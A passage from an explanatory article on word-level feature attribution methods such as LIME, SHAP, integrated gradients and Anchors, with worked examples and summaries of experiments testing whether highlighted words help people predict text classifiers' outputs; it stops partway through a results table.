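# Whether Word-Level Feature Attribution Helps People Predict Model Behaviour

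## What are highlighted-word explanations, and what would it mean for them to help?

A highlighted-word explanation is a text with the words that contributed most to a machine-learning model's output marked in colour. The colours come from a *word-level attribution*, which gives each word of the input a score for how much it pushed the model towards or away from an output. Researchers have proposed hundreds of attribution techniques, for images and tables as well as text, and people use them to check a model for bias, find its errors or decide when to rely on it. In most of these uses, people assume that studying the highlights helps them predict what the model will do. Experimenters can test this directly by showing people highlights, asking them to predict the model's output, and counting how often they are right.

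### From a film review to a coloured word

Many of the experiments use text classifiers, which are programs trained on examples labelled by people to sort texts into a fixed set of classes. A classifier for film reviews might have two classes, positive and negative. For each review, it computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence.

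In an example from a UT Austin lecture, a classifier predicts the negative class for "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible!" with a confidence of 0.97. Deleting "not" and running the classifier again lowers the probability of the negative class to 0.8. Deleting "great" instead raises it slightly, and deleting "that" makes almost no difference. Each word's score is the original probability minus the new one, so "not" gets 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17 in favour of negative, "great" gets a small score in the opposite direction, and "that" gets roughly zero. Other methods compute their scores differently. LIME, which several of the experiments use, fits a simple weighted sum of words to the model's behaviour around one text. The result is still a list of scores, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes as a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one real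 number for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input.

A display turns these numbers into colour. The hue usually shows the sign of the score, so words pushing towards positive might be green and words pushing towards negative red, and the strength of the tint shows the size. In the example, "not" would be solid red, "great" would be faint green, and "that" would stay white. Some displays tint only the few highest-scoring words, and some use a single hue, which leaves the reader to guess the direction. The sign always refers to a class, not to the verdict of the review as a whole. Green on "great" means that the word raised the probability of the positive class in this sentence, even though the reviewer hated the film.

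The highlighted words may not be ones a person would pick. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) showed people hotel reviews next to the output of a classifier trained to tell genuine reviews from fakes. In one example, the classifier labelled a complaint about rude staff and a dusty room "fake" with 96.8% confidence, and the highlighted words were "My" and "family". A reader might conclude that the model links mentions of family with fake reviews, perhaps because people who invent a hotel stay have few details of the hotel to offer, but that conclusion may not hold for the next review.

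### One text or many, faithful or merely convincing

Highlights on a review are a *local explanation*, which explains the model's output for one input. A *global explanation* describes patterns the model follows across many inputs, such as a list of the words it most associates with each class. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate local understanding with the reasons for rejecting one loan application, and global understanding with the key features that govern galaxy formation. They expect people to need local explanations when they want a justification for a decision, and global ones when they want scientific understanding or a check for bias. A person who wants to predict the output on a new text needs to know something general about the model, but each set of highlights explains only one case, so the reader has to infer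 the pattern from a handful of them.

The inference can succeed only if the highlights are accurate. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

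A toy model from another UT Austin lecture illustrates the difference. The model adds up fixed word weights of −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good" and 0 for "bad". "The movie was good" scores +1 and "the movie was bad" scores −2, so both outputs look sensible. A plausible explanation of the −2 highlights "bad", but a faithful one highlights "the" and "movie", because "bad" contributes nothing. Anyone who believed the plausible explanation would expect deleting "bad" to raise the score, but it would stay at −2.

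Nobody can read off the weights of a large neural network like this, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the text. Sun describes two common checks. The comprehensiveness check deletes the highlighted words to see whether the model's confidence in its original output falls. The sufficiency check keeps only the highlighted words to see whether the model still gives its original output. Both checks can mislead, because a review with words missing is unlike the texts the model trained on, and that alone may make the model behave oddly. Highlights can also pass such checks without being useful. Sun tested whether highlights reveal how a model uses the documents supplied with a question, and found that highly faithful ones were not necessarily good indicators of this.

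### Two forecasting tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks that measure how useful explanations are to ordinary people and cost less than a trial in a hospital or a bank. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In *counterfactual simulation*, as they first described it, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what must change in the input for the model to give a different, desired output. For example, the person might say how to rewrite a film review so that the classifier switches from negative to positive.

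Their description allowed for "related variants", and one variant has since become the usual meaning of the term. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the edits themselves, by algorithm, and asked people to predict the model's output for the edited text. They chose this because it scales better than collecting creative rewrites from participants. Counterfactual simulation in this sense is predicting the model's output for a changed version of an input whose original output is known. (Arora and colleagues later went back to having people do the editing.)

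The design fits in two lines of notation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out for a model that answers questions. Let M be the model, x the original input and y = M(x) its output. Let x′ be the changed input, e an explanation of y, and P the predictor, who makes two guesses:

- without the explanation, P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation, P(x, y, e, x′)

A guess is correct when it equals M(x′). The true answer to the question appears nowhere in this scheme.

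*Simulation accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a person correctly guesses the model's output, whether or not that output is true. With two equally common outputs, random guessing averages 50%. People can often do better by using common sense or by seeing the model's outputs on a few examples, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that highlights help. Highlights help if simulation accuracy is higher with them than in a *no-explanation control*, where people see the same examples and model outputs but no explanations. The comparison must also rule out leakage, where the explanation gives away the output to be predicted.

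### Predicting the model is not the same as being right, pleased or trusting

In a talk on their paper, Hase and Bansal say that the quality of an explanation "can mean many things", including building trust and exposing unfairness. Much confusion about highlights comes from mistaking a result about one kind of benefit for a result about another.

Predicting a model's output is easy to confuse with predicting the true answer, because a good model is usually right. The two predictions differ when the model errs. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier predicted positive for this review: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." On any natural reading the reviewer disliked the film, so a person who answers "negative" has understood the review but failed to predict the model. LIME's word scores show where the output came from. "Funny" and "moment" count towards positive, and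 "sucks" counts against it with a weight of only −0.23. These scores help someone trying to predict the classifier's output, but hinder someone trying to work out what the reviewer thought.

One counterfactual item is an edited version of the same review: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The two positive words are still there, and "bothers" has replaced the similar word "sucks", so someone using the scores would expect the output to stay positive, and it did.

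If an experiment doesn't separate predicting a model's output from knowing the correct answer, participants can score well without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal's text classifier was right on about 81% of its test reviews, so someone who knew nothing about it but judged the sentiment of every review perfectly would reach a simulation accuracy of about 81% on an ordinary sample. To prevent this, they chose reviews so that correct and incorrect outputs were equally common in each class, which lowers that person's accuracy to 50%. Arora and colleagues instead used a task that people do poorly. People are right only about 60% of the time when they try to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, compared with 88% and 90% for the study's two classifiers, so participants have few firm opinions of their own to confuse with their predictions of the model.

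Other experiments test whether explanations help people find the correct answer, and Arora and colleagues distinguish these from their own. Lai and Tan, for example, studied whether explanations help people spot fake reviews. This is a reasonable goal, but a person who sees the output of a classifier that is right nine times in ten can improve their answers by copying it, without learning anything about how it works.

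Liking an explanation is also different from being helped by it. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They then checked whether people who rated an explanation higher were more often correct about the edited text, and found no evidence that they were. For text, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is compatible with a modest link, as they acknowledge, but it doesn't justify using ratings in place of a test. One reason to expect ratings and accuracy to differ is that, according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. In the toy model above, for example,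 most people would surely prefer the highlight on "bad".

Finally, trust is the confidence a person places in the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim give aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a trusted system and also list it among the systems that need no explanation, so people can trust a system without understanding it. Better understanding can also lower trust. A person who learns from the highlights that one funny moment may outweigh "sucks" will predict the film classifier better and ought to trust it less. Highlights may also leave trust unchanged. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which none of the visual explanations of an age-guessing model affected people's trust in it.

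### Why forecasting stands in for understanding

Understanding is hard to observe, but an experimenter can mark a prediction right or wrong. Before researchers used prediction tests, they often settled for what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Hase and Bansal treat successful prediction on new inputs as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. Similarly, a pupil who has grasped a rule can apply it to a sum that was not in the lesson. Researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well people can predict a model's behaviour. The early experiments used small classifiers, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the term to large language models that explain their own answers.

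Forecasting is also useful in practice because people who deploy a complex system can't test it on every input it will meet, so they have to predict how it will behave on the rest. Someone who could reliably predict where a classifier will fail would know when to overrule it.

But simulation accuracy can understate how well a person understands a model. To predict an output, the person must know the model's cues and also combine them, and someone may know the cues but fail to combine them. Arora and colleagues point to work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who asked people to predict the outputs of models that estimate property prices. People could do this for a linear model with two features but not for one with eight, even though a linear model only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

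Prediction is even harder because many language models do not simply add up the effects of individual words. Stanford NLP's *Sentiment Analysis*, a public demonstration of a model that builds up the sentiment of a sentence from its phrases, includes the example "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty." The model had learned that "funny" and "witty" are positive, but it still classifies the whole sentence as negative. A person who had correctly learned both cues from highlights on other reviews, and then added them together, would wrongly predict positive. Because people may know a few cues without knowing how they combine, Arora and colleagues also measured how far participants could lower the model's confidence by editing a text, a task in which knowing one or two cues can be enough.

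## How do LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Anchors score words?

Deleting one word at a time, as in the "that movie was not great" example, measures each word's effect only while all the other words are present. LIME and SHAP test many combinations of missing words, integrated gradients uses a neural network's internal calculations, and Anchors looks for a few words that are enough to keep the output the same when other words change. The scores therefore mean different things, and a reader needs to know which meaning applies in order to predict the model's output on another text.

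### LIME: a weighted sum fitted around one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain any classifier. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only sends inputs to the classifier and records the outputs, so it works without access to the classifier's internals. For text, it describes every altered copy by a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each distinct word of the original: 1 if the copy still has the word and 0 if it does not. The procedure has five steps:

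1. Make many copies of the text and delete random words from each. The program first draws how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws which ones. By default, all occurrences of a chosen word go together.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
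4. Fit a weighted sum of the ones and zeros to the recorded probabilities, using only a few words and letting the heavily weighted copies count most.
5. Highlight those few words, using the fitted coefficients as their scores.

In symbols, the explanation of a text x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, G is the set of weighted sums that LIME may choose from, and g is one of them. The first term measures how badly g matches the classifier near x:

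L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros for copy z. The second term, Ω(g), limits the explanation to K words, because it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those words by ordinary least squares.

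The closeness kernel gives each copy the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) shows that the weight then depends only on how many words are missing. If a copy is missing a fraction t of its distinct words, D equals 1 − √(1 − t), and the released program gives the copy a weight of exp(−D²/2ν²), with ν set to 0.25 by default. A copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. The program deletes about half the words on average, so the "local" region around a review includes many texts that no reviewer would write.

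A user must choose the number of copies, the number of words to show and the kernel width. The LIME package's documentation lists defaults of 5,000 copies, ten words and a width of 25, which corresponds to ν = 0.25 because the program multiplies the distance by 100. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* that chance can change the selected words from one run to the next. Using more copies reduces this effect but takes more computing time. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and in one of their examples the word "came" had a negative score at ν = 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. A reader who sees only the word's colour cannot tell that another width would have reversed it.

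A high LIME score means the classifier's output tends to be higher on copies of the text that keep the word than on copies that lack it. It does not mean the word will have the same effect in a different text, because every copy contains only words from the original.

### Two words worked by hand

Suppose that a review contains only two words that matter, "funny" and "sucks". There are four possible copies, and the classifier gives each a probability of the positive class:

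| Words present | Classifier's probability | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| "funny" and "sucks" | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| "funny" only | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| "sucks" only | 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0.6 |

LIME fits an intercept b and two coefficients so that b + w₁·(funny) + w₂·(sucks) is as close as possible to the probabilities. With neither word present, the sum is b, so b = 0.6. Adding "funny" raises the probability to 0.9, so w₁ = +0.3, and adding "sucks" instead lowers it to 0.3, so w₂ = −0.3. These values also give the exact probability for the copy with both words, 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6, even though we didn't use that copy to find them.

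Because the error is zero on every copy, the closeness weights don't affect the scores, whatever the kernel width. The released program also applies a small penalty for large coefficients, which would shrink both scores very slightly. The fit is perfect because each word has the same effect whether or not the other is present, which is often untrue of real text.

The display would show "funny" in green and "sucks" in an equally strong red. The two cancel, but the classifier still predicts positive because of the intercept of 0.6, which doesn't belong to any word and so isn't highlighted. Someone who knew all three numbers could predict the output for every copy. With only the colours, they could tell whether deleting a word would raise or lower the probability, but not whether it would end up above or below 0.5.

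### Checking LIME on models simple enough to write down

People can check whether LIME finds the words a model uses if the model is small enough for them to know those words already. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words on average.

Mardaoui and Garreau derived LIME's scores mathematically. They assume that the model's input is a TF-IDF vector, a list with one number per word. Each number is the word's count in the text multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents, and the vector is then rescaled to length one. They also leave out the step that selects K words, so every word in the text keeps a score.

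Their first theorem shows that, as the number of copies grows, the scores converge to fixed values that depend on the model, the text and LIME's settings. The number of copies the proof requires includes the factor e^(10/ν²). At the default width this factor is e^160, or roughly 10^69, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run with 5,000 copies. In their experiments, however, 100 runs at the default settings gave scores close to the values the theory predicts.

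They also prove that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each word's settled LIME score is the sum of its settled scores for those two. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so each word's settled score for the forest is the average of its settled scores for the trees.

When a model is a decision tree that tests whether words are present, LIME's scores identify the words it uses. If the tree outputs 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. A more complex tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave those three words clearly positive scores and the rest scores near zero. When a condition requires p words together, the formulas imply that each scores about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) more than an irrelevant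 word, given a wide kernel and a text with many distinct words. The difference is 1 for a single word and 0.5 for each of two, even though neither of the two satisfies the condition alone.

For a linear model, a word's LIME score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value in the text. This result further assumes that the kernel is infinitely wide, so it weights all copies equally, and that every word makes up only a small part of the text's TF-IDF vector. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the formula matched LIME's output well even at the default kernel width.

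Under this formula, the same word, with the same coefficient in the model, gets a fainter colour in a long review than in a short one, because the rescaling to length one shrinks each word's TF-IDF value when the text has many other words. For a linear model, a reader can therefore expect a word's score to keep its sign in the next review, but not its size. Mardaoui and Garreau leave more complex models to future work, so their proofs do not establish whether even the sign stays the same for a modern language model.

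### SHAP: averaging over every order of words

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where φ₀ is a starting value and φᵢ is the score of word i. They then asked which scores of this form satisfy three conditions:

- *Local accuracy*: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output for the text.
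- *Missingness*: a word that is absent from the text gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other words, its score does not fall.

Only one set of scores satisfies all three. These are the Shapley values, which come from a problem in game theory: how to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its players. If F is the set of words and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, the Shapley value of word i is

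φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding word i, taken over all orders in which the words can be added one by one.

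The two words in the review can be added in two orders. Adding "funny" first raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, and adding it after "sucks" raises it from 0.3 to 0.6. Both changes are +0.3, so the Shapley value of "funny" is +0.3. The same calculation gives −0.3 for "sucks". These scores match LIME's, as expected when the effects of the words add up.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) defines v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the words in S, treating the missing words as unknown rather than deleting them. The starting value φ₀ is then the average output when nothing is known about the input. Exact calculation is rarely possible, because a text with only 20 distinct words has more than a million subsets and the averages are hard to estimate. Practical versions sample the subsets and often assume that features are independent, although words in a sentence are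 not.

One of these versions, Kernel SHAP, shows how close the method is to LIME. It fits the same kind of weighted sum, but it drops the penalty Ω and replaces the closeness kernel by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where M is the number of words, k is the number that the copy keeps, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. With ten words, a copy that keeps nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that keeps only one. A copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's default kernel gives the one-word copy almost no weight. Kernel SHAP counts it as much as the nearly complete text, because a word's effect when it stands almost alone matters as much to the Shapley average as its effect when it comes last.

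To test SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit for an output they already knew, rather than predict one. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the symptoms, and their answers agreed with SHAP much more often than with the other methods tested. SHAP gives each symptom +1, the average of its effect when added first (+5) and when added second (−3). Yet removing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. So agreement with people's sense of fair credit is a poor substitute for testing whether SHAP helps them predict outputs.

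A high SHAP score means that revealing the word raises the model's expected output for this text, on average over all orders in which the words could be revealed. The score does not predict what the model will do if someone removes the word or puts it in another sentence.

### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes from a blank input

A neural network first turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its output changes smoothly as those numbers change. The gradient is how fast the output rises when one of the numbers rises slightly. A score based on the gradient alone can be zero for an input that matters, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In their example, the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input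 and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the slope along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For text, a word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

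In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and completeness can be used to check whether that was enough. The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images. For text, they recommend an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual word, because they observe that unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings during training.

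"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies integrated gradients to a classifier that reads a question and predicts what type of answer it needs. In questions that need a number, the method sensibly highlighted "how many". In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, it highlighted "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no answer. An engineer would reasonably suspect that the classifier had learned a chance pattern in its training data, but would have to try other questions containing "charles" to find out.

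Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit for the same output differently. Consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", and a reader trying to predict the model gets a different hint from each.

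A high integrated-gradients score means that the word accounts for much of the difference between the outputs for this text and for the baseline, but not that strengthening the word's signal would raise the output further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, neither this method nor SHAP supports that inference in general, and that a score of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature.

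### Anchors: a few words that are enough

LIME's scores don't indicate which other texts they apply to, a weakness for anyone using them to predict a model's behaviour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, described this weakness in *Anchors* (2018). In their example, LIME explained a sentiment classifier by scoring "not" as positive in one sentence, where it was part of "not bad". A reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in the next sentence, where it did not.

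An anchor is an if-then rule that states its own conditions. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is: if the text contains "not" and "bad", predict positive. Formally, a set of words A from the text x is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) given that z contains A ) ≥ τ

where z is a random altered copy of the text and the threshold τ is usually 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's *precision*. Among rules that reach the threshold, the method prefers the one with the greatest *coverage*, which is the share of texts to which the rule applies. It builds rules up one word at a time, keeps the most promising candidates at each stage, and spends most of its queries on those that are hard to tell apart.

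The released Anchors program differs from the published description. The 2018 paper replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type, which keeps the sentences readable. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) found that the program by default replaces each of those words with the placeholder "UNK" with probability one half. The program also looks for the shortest rule that passes the threshold, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation.

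The two-word review shows how an anchor differs from a list of scores. Suppose the classifier predicts positive whenever the probability is above 0.5. The output is always positive when "funny" is present, because the probability is 0.9 without "sucks" and 0.6 with it. If "sucks" stays and "funny" is either kept or removed, the output is positive only half the time. The anchor is therefore "funny" alone. It leaves out "sucks", which lowers the probability by 0.3, because that drop is too small to change the output.

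Lopardo and colleagues studied Anchors on simple models. They assumed that the model reads TF-IDF vectors and that the search tries every possible rule, which is much like the setup in the LIME analysis. For linear classifiers, the method adds words to the anchor one at a time, starting with those that push hardest towards the output, until the precision is high enough. They tested the actual Anchors program on logistic models and found that this held best when the classifier was unsure. When the classifier was very confident, many different rules passed the precision threshold and the program picked among them more or less at random.

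They also found that an anchor can mislead. Suppose a classifier predicts positive only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. But if a review contains "very" five times, random replacement removes all five in only one of 32 copies on average. Keeping "good" alone then gives a precision of about 97%, so the anchor omits "very". With four occurrences, the precision is about 94%, just below the threshold, and the anchor includes "very". Someone who learned from the review with five occurrences that "good" is sufficient would wrongly predict positive for a review that contains "good" but not "very".

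The model nearly always repeats its output on altered copies of this text that keep all the words in the anchor. The anchor does not cover texts that lack any of those words. The 95% rate may also not hold for sentences written by someone else, because the program measured it on altered copies of a single text.

### What the first LIME experiments asked people to do

The 2016 paper reported three experiments with people. The first two used online discussion posts about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on these posts was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but it relied partly on irrelevant details such as the word "Posting" in the message headers. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It was right on 88.6% of the held-out posts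 and 69.0% of the web pages.

In the first experiment, people recruited online saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the display had 100 participants. Most chose correctly, and they did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. They also did better when the program chose posts whose highlights together covered many important words than when it chose posts at random. The experiment compared explanation methods and had no control group without explanations.

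In the second experiment, people improved the worse classifier by marking highlighted words for removal. Ten participants each looked at ten posts, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained a separate classifier for each participant. Five new people then worked on each of the ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose substantially after less than 11 minutes of work per classifier. Participants had to recognise that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but they did not have to predict the classifier's output for any particular post.

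In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, then showed the same predictions with the important parts of each image marked. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No control group saw the photographs a second time without the markings, so part of the change may come from having longer to think.

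None of the three experiments measured simulation accuracy. The husky experiment came closest, since a student who noticed the snow could probably predict the model's output for a new photograph, but nobody asked the students to try. The results support using LIME to spot a model that relies on the wrong things, because recognising one absurd cue can be enough to do that.

In the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict the outputs of classifiers for tables of personal data and of a system that answers questions about images. The students could also answer "I don't know". On questions about the first image, students without explanations made a prediction 39.8% of the time and were right in 61.5% of those cases. After one LIME explanation, they made a prediction 71.5% of the time and were right in 57.5% of those cases. After one anchor, they made a prediction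 31.9% of the time and were right in 93.0% of those cases. LIME's scores made the students more willing to predict but did not make their predictions more reliable, though the experiment included no text classifier.

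## Can people read the model's output off the highlights on the same text?

People usually can. In experiments, people shown a text with its highlights, or only the highlighted words, often guess the model's output correctly for 75–90% of texts. But highlights on the tested text can reveal the output, so people may guess correctly without understanding the model.

### Ten or twenty words in a film review

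Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ran an early and large experiment of this kind. A small neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and online posts as about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 83.2% of test reviews and 93.9% of test posts.

Crowd workers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words, guessed the classifier's output and rated their confidence. Nguyen chose the words in five ways: at random, with LIME using 500 altered copies of the text, with LIME using 5,000, by omission (deleting one word at a time) and by saliency (the gradient of the output with respect to each word). Five workers judged each display, giving 8,100 judgements on reviews and 7,200 on posts.

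Nguyen deliberately included many of the classifier's mistakes: 62 of the 162 reviews and 44 of the 144 posts. Someone who always gave the text's true class would therefore have been right on 62% of the reviews and 69% of the posts. The workers' simulation accuracy was:

| How the words were chosen | Film reviews | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
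| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Saliency | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Highlights helped most where the classifier had wrongly called a positive review negative. Workers guessed 36% of these outputs correctly with ten random words highlighted, and 78% with ten words chosen by omission. To guess correctly, they had to set aside their own reading of the review.

Showing 20 words instead of 10 lowered accuracy on reviews by one to three percentage points for the three best methods, and raised it on posts by two to four. A few words like "terrific" can reveal a review's sentiment, while the evidence for a post's topic is usually spread over more words. Nguyen does not compare the methods for speed, and reports only that workers who answered faster were very slightly more confident (rank correlations of −0.08 for reviews and −0.06 for posts).

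The comparison with random highlights probably exaggerates the benefit, because no workers saw the reviews without highlights. With ten random words highlighted, workers guessed the model's output right on only 65% of the positive reviews it had classified correctly and 48% of the negative ones. Most people can judge a film review better than that, so some workers probably trusted the highlights over the text.

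### Do automatic tests pick the highlights that help people?

Nguyen also scored the highlights without people, using two measures. The switching point is the share of a text's words that must go, most important first, before the output changes. The other measure, AOPC, is the average drop in the classifier's confidence as the top words disappear one after another:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k words) ]

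Here f is the probability of the predicted class, k runs from 1 to K = 10, and the result is averaged over all texts.

On film reviews, the output changed after 68% of the words were deleted in random order, 20% in the order given by LIME with 500 copies, 7% with 5,000 copies, and 6% for omission and saliency. This ranking roughly matches the human results, but the sizes of the differences do not. Increasing LIME's copies from 500 to 5,000 cut the deletions needed by two thirds but raised human accuracy by only five points.

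The match was weaker for individual texts. The correlation between a review's AOPC and the share of workers who guessed the model's output for it ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the output was positive or negative and right or wrong. The correlation was negative for one group of correctly classified posts.

One email shows that highlights can pass the automatic test without helping people predict the output. The email came from the atheism newsgroup, but the classifier confidently predicted Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "question", and deleting a few of them was enough to change the output. All the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, but workers had no way of knowing that and guessed atheism.

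González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object that Nguyen's workers had no practice with the classifier and so probably relied only on their prior beliefs. But everyone read the same texts, and accuracy fell from about 86% to 65% when Nguyen replaced eight of the ten saliency words in each review with random ones, so the workers must have used the highlights too. They probably interpreted the highlights through the ordinary meaning of words like "hilarious", which would explain why they did badly on the email.

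### Highlights against plain text, and against sentences

González and colleagues did include a no-explanation control. They used two models that answer questions by picking out a few words from a Wikipedia passage. One was right on about 75% of the questions. They trained the other to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The 123 crowd workers guessed the model's answers from either plain passages or passages with ten highlighted tokens, and saw the model's actual answer after each guess.

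After 15 practice questions, workers predicted the sensible model's answer 45% of the time from plain text, 79% with highlights based on gradients and 84% with integrated gradients. For the odd model, the figures were 16%, 69% and 58%. Without highlights, people failed to discover the odd rule even though they saw the model's answer each time. Those who had highlights may have learned the rule, or they may have just picked an answer from the highlighted words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the highlights stayed on throughout.

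Highlights did not reliably save time. Integrated gradients halved the time per question for the odd model, from 34 to 17 seconds, but made almost no difference for the sensible one. Gradient highlights increased the time for the sensible model from 35 to 47 seconds.

Readers might do better still if someone put the scores into words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ten people trained in computational linguistics. The participants predicted the outputs of BERT, a neural language model, on 80 film reviews and 120 news articles. They saw each text with a coloured heatmap, a sentence made from a template ("The words … are most important"), or a short account written by GPT-3.5, all three based on the same integrated-gradients scores. For film reviews only, a fourth format showed an extract chosen by a separate program.

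| Explanation | Reviews, all | Reviews, model wrong | News, all | News, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 70.2% |
| Template sentence | 87.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 69.4% |
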